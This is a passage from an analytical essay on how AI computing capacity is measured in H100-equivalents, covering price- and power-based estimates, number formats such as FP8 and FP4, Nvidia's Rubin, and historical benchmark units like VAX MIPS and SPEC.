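There are 8,760 hours in a year, and the second formula assumes that the company pays for its chips around the clock.

The price of one H100e can differ from the price of an H100. According to Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar data, companies spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the fourth quarter of 2025. Dividing by the H100's price of $26,000 gives 2.3 million H100e. But the average chip sold that quarter provided about 2.3 times as much TPP per dollar as an H100, so one H100e cost about $11,200. At that price, the same spending bought 5.4 million H100e.

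Using price as the score gives the lower figure. The chips' purchase prices add up to total spending, so dividing their sum by the H100's price only expresses that spending in another unit. The resulting fleet total doesn't measure how well the buyer spent the money.

At late-2026 rents, the error is in the opposite direction. A B200 rents for $9.52 an hour and provides 2.27 H100e by peak throughput, so each H100e-hour costs $4.19, compared with $2.95 on an H100. A company that spends $10 billion a year renting B200s at this rate has about 272,000 H100e. Dividing its spending by the H100's rent would give 387,000, which is 42% too high.

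The date of the price also matters. Based on the same data and using TPP, one H100e cost about $28,000 in early 2023, in 2025 dollars. An analyst who applied that price to spending in late 2025 would underestimate the capacity by about 60%.

### The spending model for OpenAI

Epoch AI bases its main estimate of OpenAI's compute on OpenAI's electrical power. Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025.

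These are totals for whole years, while the aim is to estimate capacity at the end of each year. Spending grew 2.4-fold, so OpenAI was spending much more per month in December 2024 than in January. If the growth was steady, the annual rate at the end of 2024 was:

6.8 × ln(2.4) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ 2.4) = about $10.2 billion a year

Epoch AI then divides its rate estimate by contemporary GPU-hour prices. The table compares the results with those of the power model and gives 90% intervals in parentheses.

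| Date | From spending | From power |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) | 1.74 million (1.24–2.17 million) |

The estimates for 2025 differ by 6%, which is good evidence for both, because they start from quite different data, electricity use and rental bills. For 2024, the spending estimate is 32% higher than the power estimate, so OpenAI's capacity grew 3.2-fold during 2025 by the spending estimates and 4.5-fold by the power estimates.

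A fairly small change in price would remove the 2024 gap. At a spending rate of $10.2 billion a year, the spending model's 506,000 H100e corresponds to about $2.30 per H100e-hour, and the power model's 384,000 to about $3.03. OpenAI might have paid the higher price, or its bills might have included storage and other services. The spending rate could also be an overestimate. If growth was concentrated in late 2025 and the rate at the end of 2024 was only $7.7 billion, the spending model would match the power model at $2.30.

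Epoch AI relies on the power model because OpenAI disclosed its power at each year-end, whereas the spending model requires inferring the year-end rate from annual totals. The spending model's intervals are also wider.

### Different companies, different prices

For Anthropic, Epoch AI has no power figure for the end of 2024, so it uses spending alone. It estimates that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying $1.95 per H100e-hour:

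3,580,000,000 ÷ (1.95 × 8,760) = about 209,000 H100e

The price is the weakest part of the calculation. One-year H100 rentals cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024, but Anthropic probably got discounts for longer contracts and used cheaper TPUs and Trainium chips. Any services included in its cloud bill would raise the effective price. Epoch AI therefore allows a range of $1.50 to $2.50. At the same spending rate, that range gives 163,000 to 272,000 H100e, which is not much narrower than the published interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

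Using one company's price to estimate another's compute can cause a larger error. In 2025, Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing, 42% as much as OpenAI. At OpenAI's price per H100e-hour, and with similar growth during the year, Anthropic would have had about 690,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's power-based estimate is at least 1.1 million.

Cheaper chips could account for much of this difference. Anthropic may also have added a lot of capacity late in the year, and the power estimate comes from an OpenAI memo about a competitor, so it could be too high. Converting both companies' spending at the same price would miss any advantage Anthropic gained from cheaper chips.

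### When the H100's own price changes

The H100's price is the divisor in every price-based ratio, so a change in it affects all other chips at once. Epoch AI's estimates of the H100's purchase price fall from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. The table applies these three prices to the same chips and the same amount of money:

| H100 price | GB200 at $37,000 | TPU v7 at $12,000 | Trainium2 at $4,000 | $10 billion of spending |
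|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 1.23 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 333,000 H100e |
| $28,000 | 1.32 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 357,000 H100e |
| $26,000 | 1.42 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 385,000 H100e |

Using the 2025 price instead of the 2023 price raises every result by 15%. A company with only TPUs would appear to gain capacity because Nvidia had cut the price of a chip the company didn't own.

One-year H100 rentals fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2 range in 2024, but GPU rents rose during 2026, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). The H100 transaction index rose 4.6% in the 30 days to October 16, which would have lowered every other chip's ratio to the H100 by about 4% if other rents had stayed the same. By late November there were signs of a reversal, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden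 oversupply.

One solution is to fix the H100's price at a particular date, as Epoch AI does in its performance-per-dollar data. Changes in the H100's price then no longer affect other chips' ratios, but changes in overall market prices do. If all rents fell by a quarter, ratios based on current prices would stay the same, but ratios based on a fixed H100 price would fall by a quarter, and an H100 itself would count as 0.75 H100e.

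A current purchase price for the H100 is also becoming harder to find. H100s and H200s made up only about 1% of the spending in Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025. Used chips may become the main source of prices, and SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) describes a marketplace for them that opened in July. But a used H100 has fewer years of service left than a new B300, so the ratio of their prices would reflect the B300's longer remaining life as well as its speed.

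## How the unit's meaning shifts as hardware changes

As new H100s disappear from the market, analysts may want a more recent reference chip. Replacing the H100 is harmless if they keep the same measure, such as peak 8-bit throughput, because every figure changes by the same factor. Changing the measure is more serious because it alters the ratios between chips.

Two lines of algebra prove this. Let n be the number of chips of one model, s the model's score and Σ the sum over all models in a fleet. A is the old reference chip, B is the new one, and t is a score on a different measure:

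New reference chip: Σ(n × s) ÷ s(B) = [Σ(n × s) ÷ s(A)] × [s(A) ÷ s(B)]

New measure: Σ(n × t) ÷ t(A) = [Σ(n × s) ÷ s(A)] × [weighted average of (t ÷ t(A)) ÷ (s ÷ s(A))]

In both lines, the first bracket on the right is the old total. The first line multiplies it by a number that is the same for every fleet, so shares and growth rates don't change. At 8 bits, switching from the H100 to a GB200 GPU multiplies totals by 1,979 ÷ 5,000, so a world stock of 20 million H100e becomes 7.9 million GB200-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts the US share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, and both percentages would be the same in GB200-equivalents. Li and colleagues prove the same property for their D-PIN unit, which treats the H100 as a replaceable baseline.

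The multiplier in the second line depends on the fleet. It is the average change in each chip model's ratio to the reference chip, weighted by that model's share of the old total. Two fleets with equal totals on the old measure can therefore have different totals on the new one.

### From 16-bit to 8-bit rates

Epoch AI changed how it calculates "H100-equivalents" between 2024 and 2026 but kept the name. Its estimates published on October 9, 2024 (You and Owen) divide each chip's FP16 rate by the H100's 989 TFLOP/s. The data it released in January 2026 divide each chip's 8-bit rate by 1,979.

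The switch makes almost no difference to Nvidia's chips from that period, but it lowers the 2024 estimate for Google, by half if all of its chips were TPU v4s. The drop should be smaller than that, because the v5e and v5p each count as the same fraction of an H100 on both measures. Converting the old total exactly would require knowing Google's mix of chips.

Consider a company with 300,000 TPU v4s and 100,000 H100s that buys another 100,000 H100s:

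| Fleet | H100e at 16 bits | H100e at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 TPU v4s | 83,400 | 41,700 |
| 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Total before the purchase | 183,400 | 141,700 |
| Total after the purchase | 283,400 | 241,700 |
| Growth | 55% | 71% |

Comparing the 16-bit total before the purchase with the 8-bit total after it gives growth of 32%, which is less than the growth measured consistently in either 16-bit or 8-bit terms. If the company had bought nothing, the same comparison would make its capacity appear to have fallen by 23%.

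Recalculating the older figure from the chip counts solves this problem. Epoch AI's sales data use the 8-bit basis throughout and go back to 2022 for Nvidia and 2023 for Google, so they are a better source for trends than the 2024 estimate combined with a newer one.

Epoch AI switched because it believed 8-bit formats had become common, though its own research suggested this would happen later. In May 2025, Epoch AI searched technical reports and code for 837 notable models and identified the training format of 272. FP16 and BF16 had each taken about three years to reach half of new models, and if FP8 followed the same pattern, it would become standard around 2028. But the largest developers disclose little about their training, and Epoch AI found that the first models to use a new format tend to be near the frontier. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) already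 described FP8 training as widely adopted.

### How far 4-bit formats have spread

The same argument could soon support using 4-bit rates. Several leading open models already use 4-bit storage for their experts, the sub-networks that hold most of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), these include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese models Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V4. The first two keep their attention layers in longer formats, and DeepSeek-V4 stores most of its other parameters in FP8.

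Storing parameters in 4 bits saves memory and bandwidth but doesn't necessarily make the arithmetic faster. A chip can run at its FP4 rate only if the model's activations (the intermediate values it calculates for each input) are also in 4 bits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rounding the expert parameters to FP4 during the final stage of training, then converting them back to FP8 for the calculations. Only one part of the model's attention mechanism multiplies FP4 numbers directly.

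Using fewer bits for the activations can reduce accuracy. *VR-SparseQuant* (Khaki, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics. The model scored 87.8% in BF16, 71.1% with simple rounding of the parameters to 4 bits, and 58.9% when the activations were also in 4 bits. A more careful rounding method raised the last score to 80.0%, so the loss depends heavily on how the rounding is done.

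FP4 training has moved beyond laboratory demonstrations. Nvidia pretrained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a 550-billion-parameter model, on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4, keeping the last 16 of its 108 layers and several other components in higher-precision formats. To check whether NVFP4 harmed the model, Nvidia copied it at three points during training and continued training the copies in BF16. Their training loss, a measure of prediction error, differed from that of the NVFP4 run by less than 0.4% on average.

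Nvidia knew of no larger NVFP4 run, but this one was still smaller than a frontier run. The model uses 55 billion parameters per token, so its pretraining took roughly:

6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion = 6.6 × 10^24 operations

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* puts frontier training runs at tens to hundreds of yottaflops (10^25 to 10^26 operations and above). *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a comparison of training methods from October, leaves open whether its results hold for larger production runs.

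The speedups are also well below the increases in peak rates. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that NVFP4 made training a 4-billion-parameter model about 20% faster than BF16. Nvidia got a larger gain on a bigger model, training Llama 3.1 405B with NVFP4 on Blackwell Ultra 1.9 times as fast as in its earlier FP8 entry, but the chip's FP4 peak is three times its FP8 peak.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that FP4 is established for parts of inference and emerging for training. The companies with the largest fleets do not disclose enough for outsiders to tell how much of their work runs at FP4 rates, so 8 bits is still the safer choice for measuring total capacity.

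### Rubin's different multiples

The choice of measure matters much more with Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. The table compares one Rubin GPU with the H100 SXM, using specifications from Nvidia's product page. The upper bandwidth figure comes from Nvidia's description of the architecture, and the power range comes from *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026).

| Quantity | H100 SXM | Rubin | Multiple |
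|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit throughput (TFLOP/s) | 989 | 4,000 | 4.0 |
| Dense FP8 throughput (TFLOP/s) | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8 |
| Dense FP4 throughput, against the H100's FP8 (TFLOP/s) | 1,979 | 35,000 | 17.7 |
| Headline FP4 throughput, against the H100's FP8 (TFLOP/s) | 1,979 | 50,000 | 25.3 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 19.2–22 | 5.7–6.6 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 288 | 3.6 |
| Maximum power (W) | 700 | 1,800–2,300 | 2.6–3.3 |

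Rubin's ratio at 8 bits is 2.2 times its ratio at 16, whereas the two are almost equal for Nvidia's earlier chips. According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin has 1.4 times as many processing blocks as the GB200 and a clock 1.25 times as fast, and its matrix units do twice as much FP8 or FP4 work per cycle. Together these give a 3.5-fold gain at those precisions. The per-cycle doubling doesn't apply to 16-bit work, so the gain there is only about 1.6-fold.

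The choice of number format will therefore matter more as Rubin GPUs accumulate. Using total processing performance doesn't avoid the problem, because Rubin scores 140,000 in both FP8 and FP4, which also gives 8.8 H100e and leaves out its weaker 16-bit performance.

Epoch AI's 8-bit rule uses Rubin's FP8 rate, as it does for the GB300. Using INT8 instead would put Rubin at 0.13 H100e, because Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists an INT8 rate of only 250 TOP/s.

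Nvidia labels the headline rate of 50,000 TFLOP/s "sparse" in a footnote and gives 35,000 TFLOP/s as the dense rate. The label was less clear when Chu and colleagues wrote about the chip in February 2026. At the time, Nvidia described a feature that would find zeros in the data as they arose and skip them, without discarding any other values. Chu and colleagues reported that many engineers doubted it would work well.

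Later descriptions are closer to the older kind of sparsity. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Rubin keeps two of every four values and skips those near zero, and that operators have to turn the feature on. Nvidia presented tests in which accuracy stayed close to that of dense calculations. Even if that holds generally, the headline figure includes multiplications that the chip does not perform. Halving the figure would not give the dense rate, because Rubin's sparse FP4 rate is only 1.43 times its dense rate.

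Rubin's dense FP4 peak is 8.75 times its BF16 peak, but measured gains are again smaller. Khaki and colleagues found that FP4 matrix multiplications ran 1.7 to 3.1 times as fast as BF16 ones, including the time to convert the activations.

These differences can change the apparent size of a national project. Nvidia and the Japanese company Noetra plan a data center with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would count as 111,000 H100e at 16 bits, 243,000 at 8 bits and 486,000 in dense FP4. It would count as 695,000 at the headline FP4 rate and 158,000 to 181,000 by memory bandwidth.

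### The VAX and SPEC's reference computers

Computer makers have used reference machines before. One was the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer that Digital Equipment Corporation introduced in 1977. The industry came to treat it as running one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) because it was about as fast as an IBM computer already known as a 1-MIPS machine. *A Characterization of Processor Performance in the VAX-11/780* (Emer and Clark, 1984) reported an average of 10.6 clock cycles per instruction. At five million cycles per second, the VAX ran only about half a million instructions per second.

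A "10-MIPS" workstation of the late 1980s therefore ran some program ten times as fast as a VAX-11/780, whatever its own instruction rate. The program was often Dhrystone, a small benchmark that the VAX completed 1,757 times per second. Makers of small processors still divide Dhrystone results by 1,757 and call the answer MIPS, decades after the last VAX-11/780 was built. The unit remained in use because it had become a fixed number. An H100e defined by peak throughput can remain in use in the same way, as 1,979 TFLOP/s at 8 bits. An H100e defined by benchmarks or prices is less stable, because software has made the H100 faster and its price keeps changing.

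SPEC, a consortium founded in 1988 to create better benchmarks, also started with the VAX. It timed a set of real programs and divided the VAX's time on each by the tested computer's time. SPEC replaced the reference machine several times:

| SPEC processor suite | Reference machine | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 and 1992 | VAX-11/780 | 1 |
| 1995 | Sun SPARCstation 10/40 | 1 |
| 2000 | Sun Ultra 5/10, 300 MHz | 100 |
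| 2006 | Sun Ultra Enterprise 2, 296 MHz | 1 |
| 2017 | Sun Fire V490, 2,100 MHz | 1 |

SPEC adopted its 2006 reference machine because the old one could not hold enough memory for the new programs, even though the new machine had a slightly slower clock. The H100 has a similar limitation, since it has no FP4 mode and too little memory to run the largest models efficiently. Li's Inference Performance Index already uses the GB300 as its reference.

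SPEC changed its benchmark programs along with the reference machine, so the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones. SPEC offers no formula for converting results from one suite to another. The only reliable way to compare two computers from different eras is to run the same suite on both.

### Averages of ratios

The rescaling proof assumes that each chip has a single score before anyone divides by the reference. An analyst who first divides several results by the reference chip's and then averages them can lose this protection. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, demonstrated the problem with the running times of three processors, R, M and Z, on five benchmarks. The table gives the arithmetic mean of each processor's times relative to the reference, so lower is better:

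| Reference | R | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| M | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Z | 1.50 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

Whichever processor is the reference comes out fastest. Fleming and Wallace's solution is the geometric mean, which multiplies k ratios together and takes the kth root. By this mean, Z is the fastest with any of the three as the reference, M is about 1% slower and R about 18% slower. The reference cancels out because the geometric mean of a set of ratios equals one geometric mean divided by another:

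Geometric mean of (x ÷ r) = geometric mean of x ÷ geometric mean of r

When the ratios are combined with an arithmetic mean, the H20's value in H100s depends on which chip is the reference. With the H100 as the reference, the H20's ratios are 0.15 for arithmetic speed and 1.19 for memory bandwidth, which average 0.67. With the H20 as the reference, the H100's ratios are 6.69 and 0.84, which average 3.76, so the H20 is worth 1 ÷ 3.76, or 0.27 of an H100. The geometric mean gives 0.42 whichever chip is the reference.

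A weighted unit like D-PIN's has the same weakness if someone divides each specification by the matching specification of a new chip and keeps the old weights. Rescaling the finished scores instead avoids this weakness.

The geometric mean makes comparisons consistent but not realistic. Smith (1988) objected in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* that it does not track the total time a computer takes to finish a set of jobs. In the earlier inference example with 32 users, the H20 was worth 0.28 or 0.77 H100e, depending on the cache, so the geometric-mean rating of 0.42 would mislead an operator in either case.

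### Fixed-base and chained indexes

Price statisticians face a similar problem when people change what they buy. A fixed-base index keeps one period's weights throughout. A chained index compares each period with the one before it, using more recent weights, and multiplies the changes together. For computing capacity, the quantities are chip counts and the weights are the chips' scores. A series in H100e is a fixed-base index as long as the measure used to score chips stays the same.

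Suppose the company with TPU v4s and H100s adds 50,000 Rubin GPUs in the third year:

| Year | Fleet | H100e at 16 bits | H100e at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 TPU v4s and 100,000 H100s | 183,400 | 141,700 |
| 2 | The same, plus 100,000 H100s | 283,400 | 241,700 |
| 3 | The same, plus 50,000 Rubin GPUs | 485,600 | 683,800 |

With 16-bit weights throughout, capacity grows 2.65-fold. With 8-bit weights, it grows 4.83-fold. If the company did most of its work in 16 bits during the first interval and in 8 bits during the second, a chained index uses each measure in turn:

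(283,400 ÷ 183,400) × (683,800 ÷ 241,700) = 4.37

Dividing the last 8-bit total directly by the first 16-bit total gives 3.73. The chained result is better because each step compares two fleets on the same measure.

The US government began using chained weights for its main measure of economic growth in 1996 because computer prices were falling fast. Using older, higher prices gave computers too much weight and overstated growth. Chip scores can become outdated in the same way, although analysts choose them rather than observing them in a market.

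Chaining has its own error, known as chain drift. Suppose the company replaced its 300,000 v4s with 100,000 H100s in the second year and reversed the exchange in the third. Its fleet would be back where it started, but the chained index would be 23% lower:

(200,000 ÷ 183,400) × (141,700 ÷ 200,000) = 0.77

The chained totals for individual companies also generally don't sum to the chained total for the industry, so the method is useful for measuring growth rates but not for calculating each owner's share of the world's stock.

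### Options for the unit

Keeping the H100 as the reference chip preserves comparisons with everything published since 2024, and its definition is easy to freeze. The main drawback is that the numbers grow quickly, because new capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Switching from thousands to millions or billions solves this with no downside. The H100 also lacks an FP4 mode, but this matters only if analysts adopt a 4-bit measure.

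A unit based on Blackwell or Rubin would have an FP4 rate to use in conversions and would suit current inference tests better. At 8 bits, the 20 million H100e would become about 2.3 million Rubin-equivalents. But for peak throughput, changing the unit only rescales the numbers, and two similar-looking units would then be in use. Confusing them would cause an error of a factor of 8.8 at 8 bits. Rubin is also an awkward reference because its advantage over the H100 varies so much between formats. An H100 would count as 0.11 of a Rubin GPU at 8 bits and 0.25 at 16.

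Analysts who return to plain operations per second no longer need a reference chip, but they still have to choose a number format. Li and colleagues describe several attempts to define a unit. The Chinese company DataCanvas bills customers in a unit of 312 TFLOP/s in FP16 for one hour, which is the A100's 16-bit rate, although the unit doesn't name the chip. Some Chinese statistics instead convert capacity to FP32, a format in which Rubin reaches only 130 TFLOP/s. For their planned futures, CME and Silicon Data first defined a unit as one hour of an H100 running FP16, with preset coefficients for converting other chips, but the separate H100 and B200 contracts need no conversion.

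Publishing several measures is the most informative option. Epoch AI already does this to some extent. It uses 8-bit throughput for its sales data, TPP for performance per dollar, and a separate index for inference capacity, which has recently grown much faster than 8-bit throughput. But publishing several measures also lets readers pick whichever figure suits their argument.

The best compromise is to keep the H100 and 8-bit throughput for the main series, and add memory bandwidth and 16-bit throughput once Rubin makes up a large share of the stock. The chip counts behind each total matter more than the choice of reference chip, because others can use them to recalculate the total on any measure. If FP4 becomes standard for training, analysts should recalculate the whole series in FP4 and publish at least a year of figures on both the 8-bit and FP4 measures.
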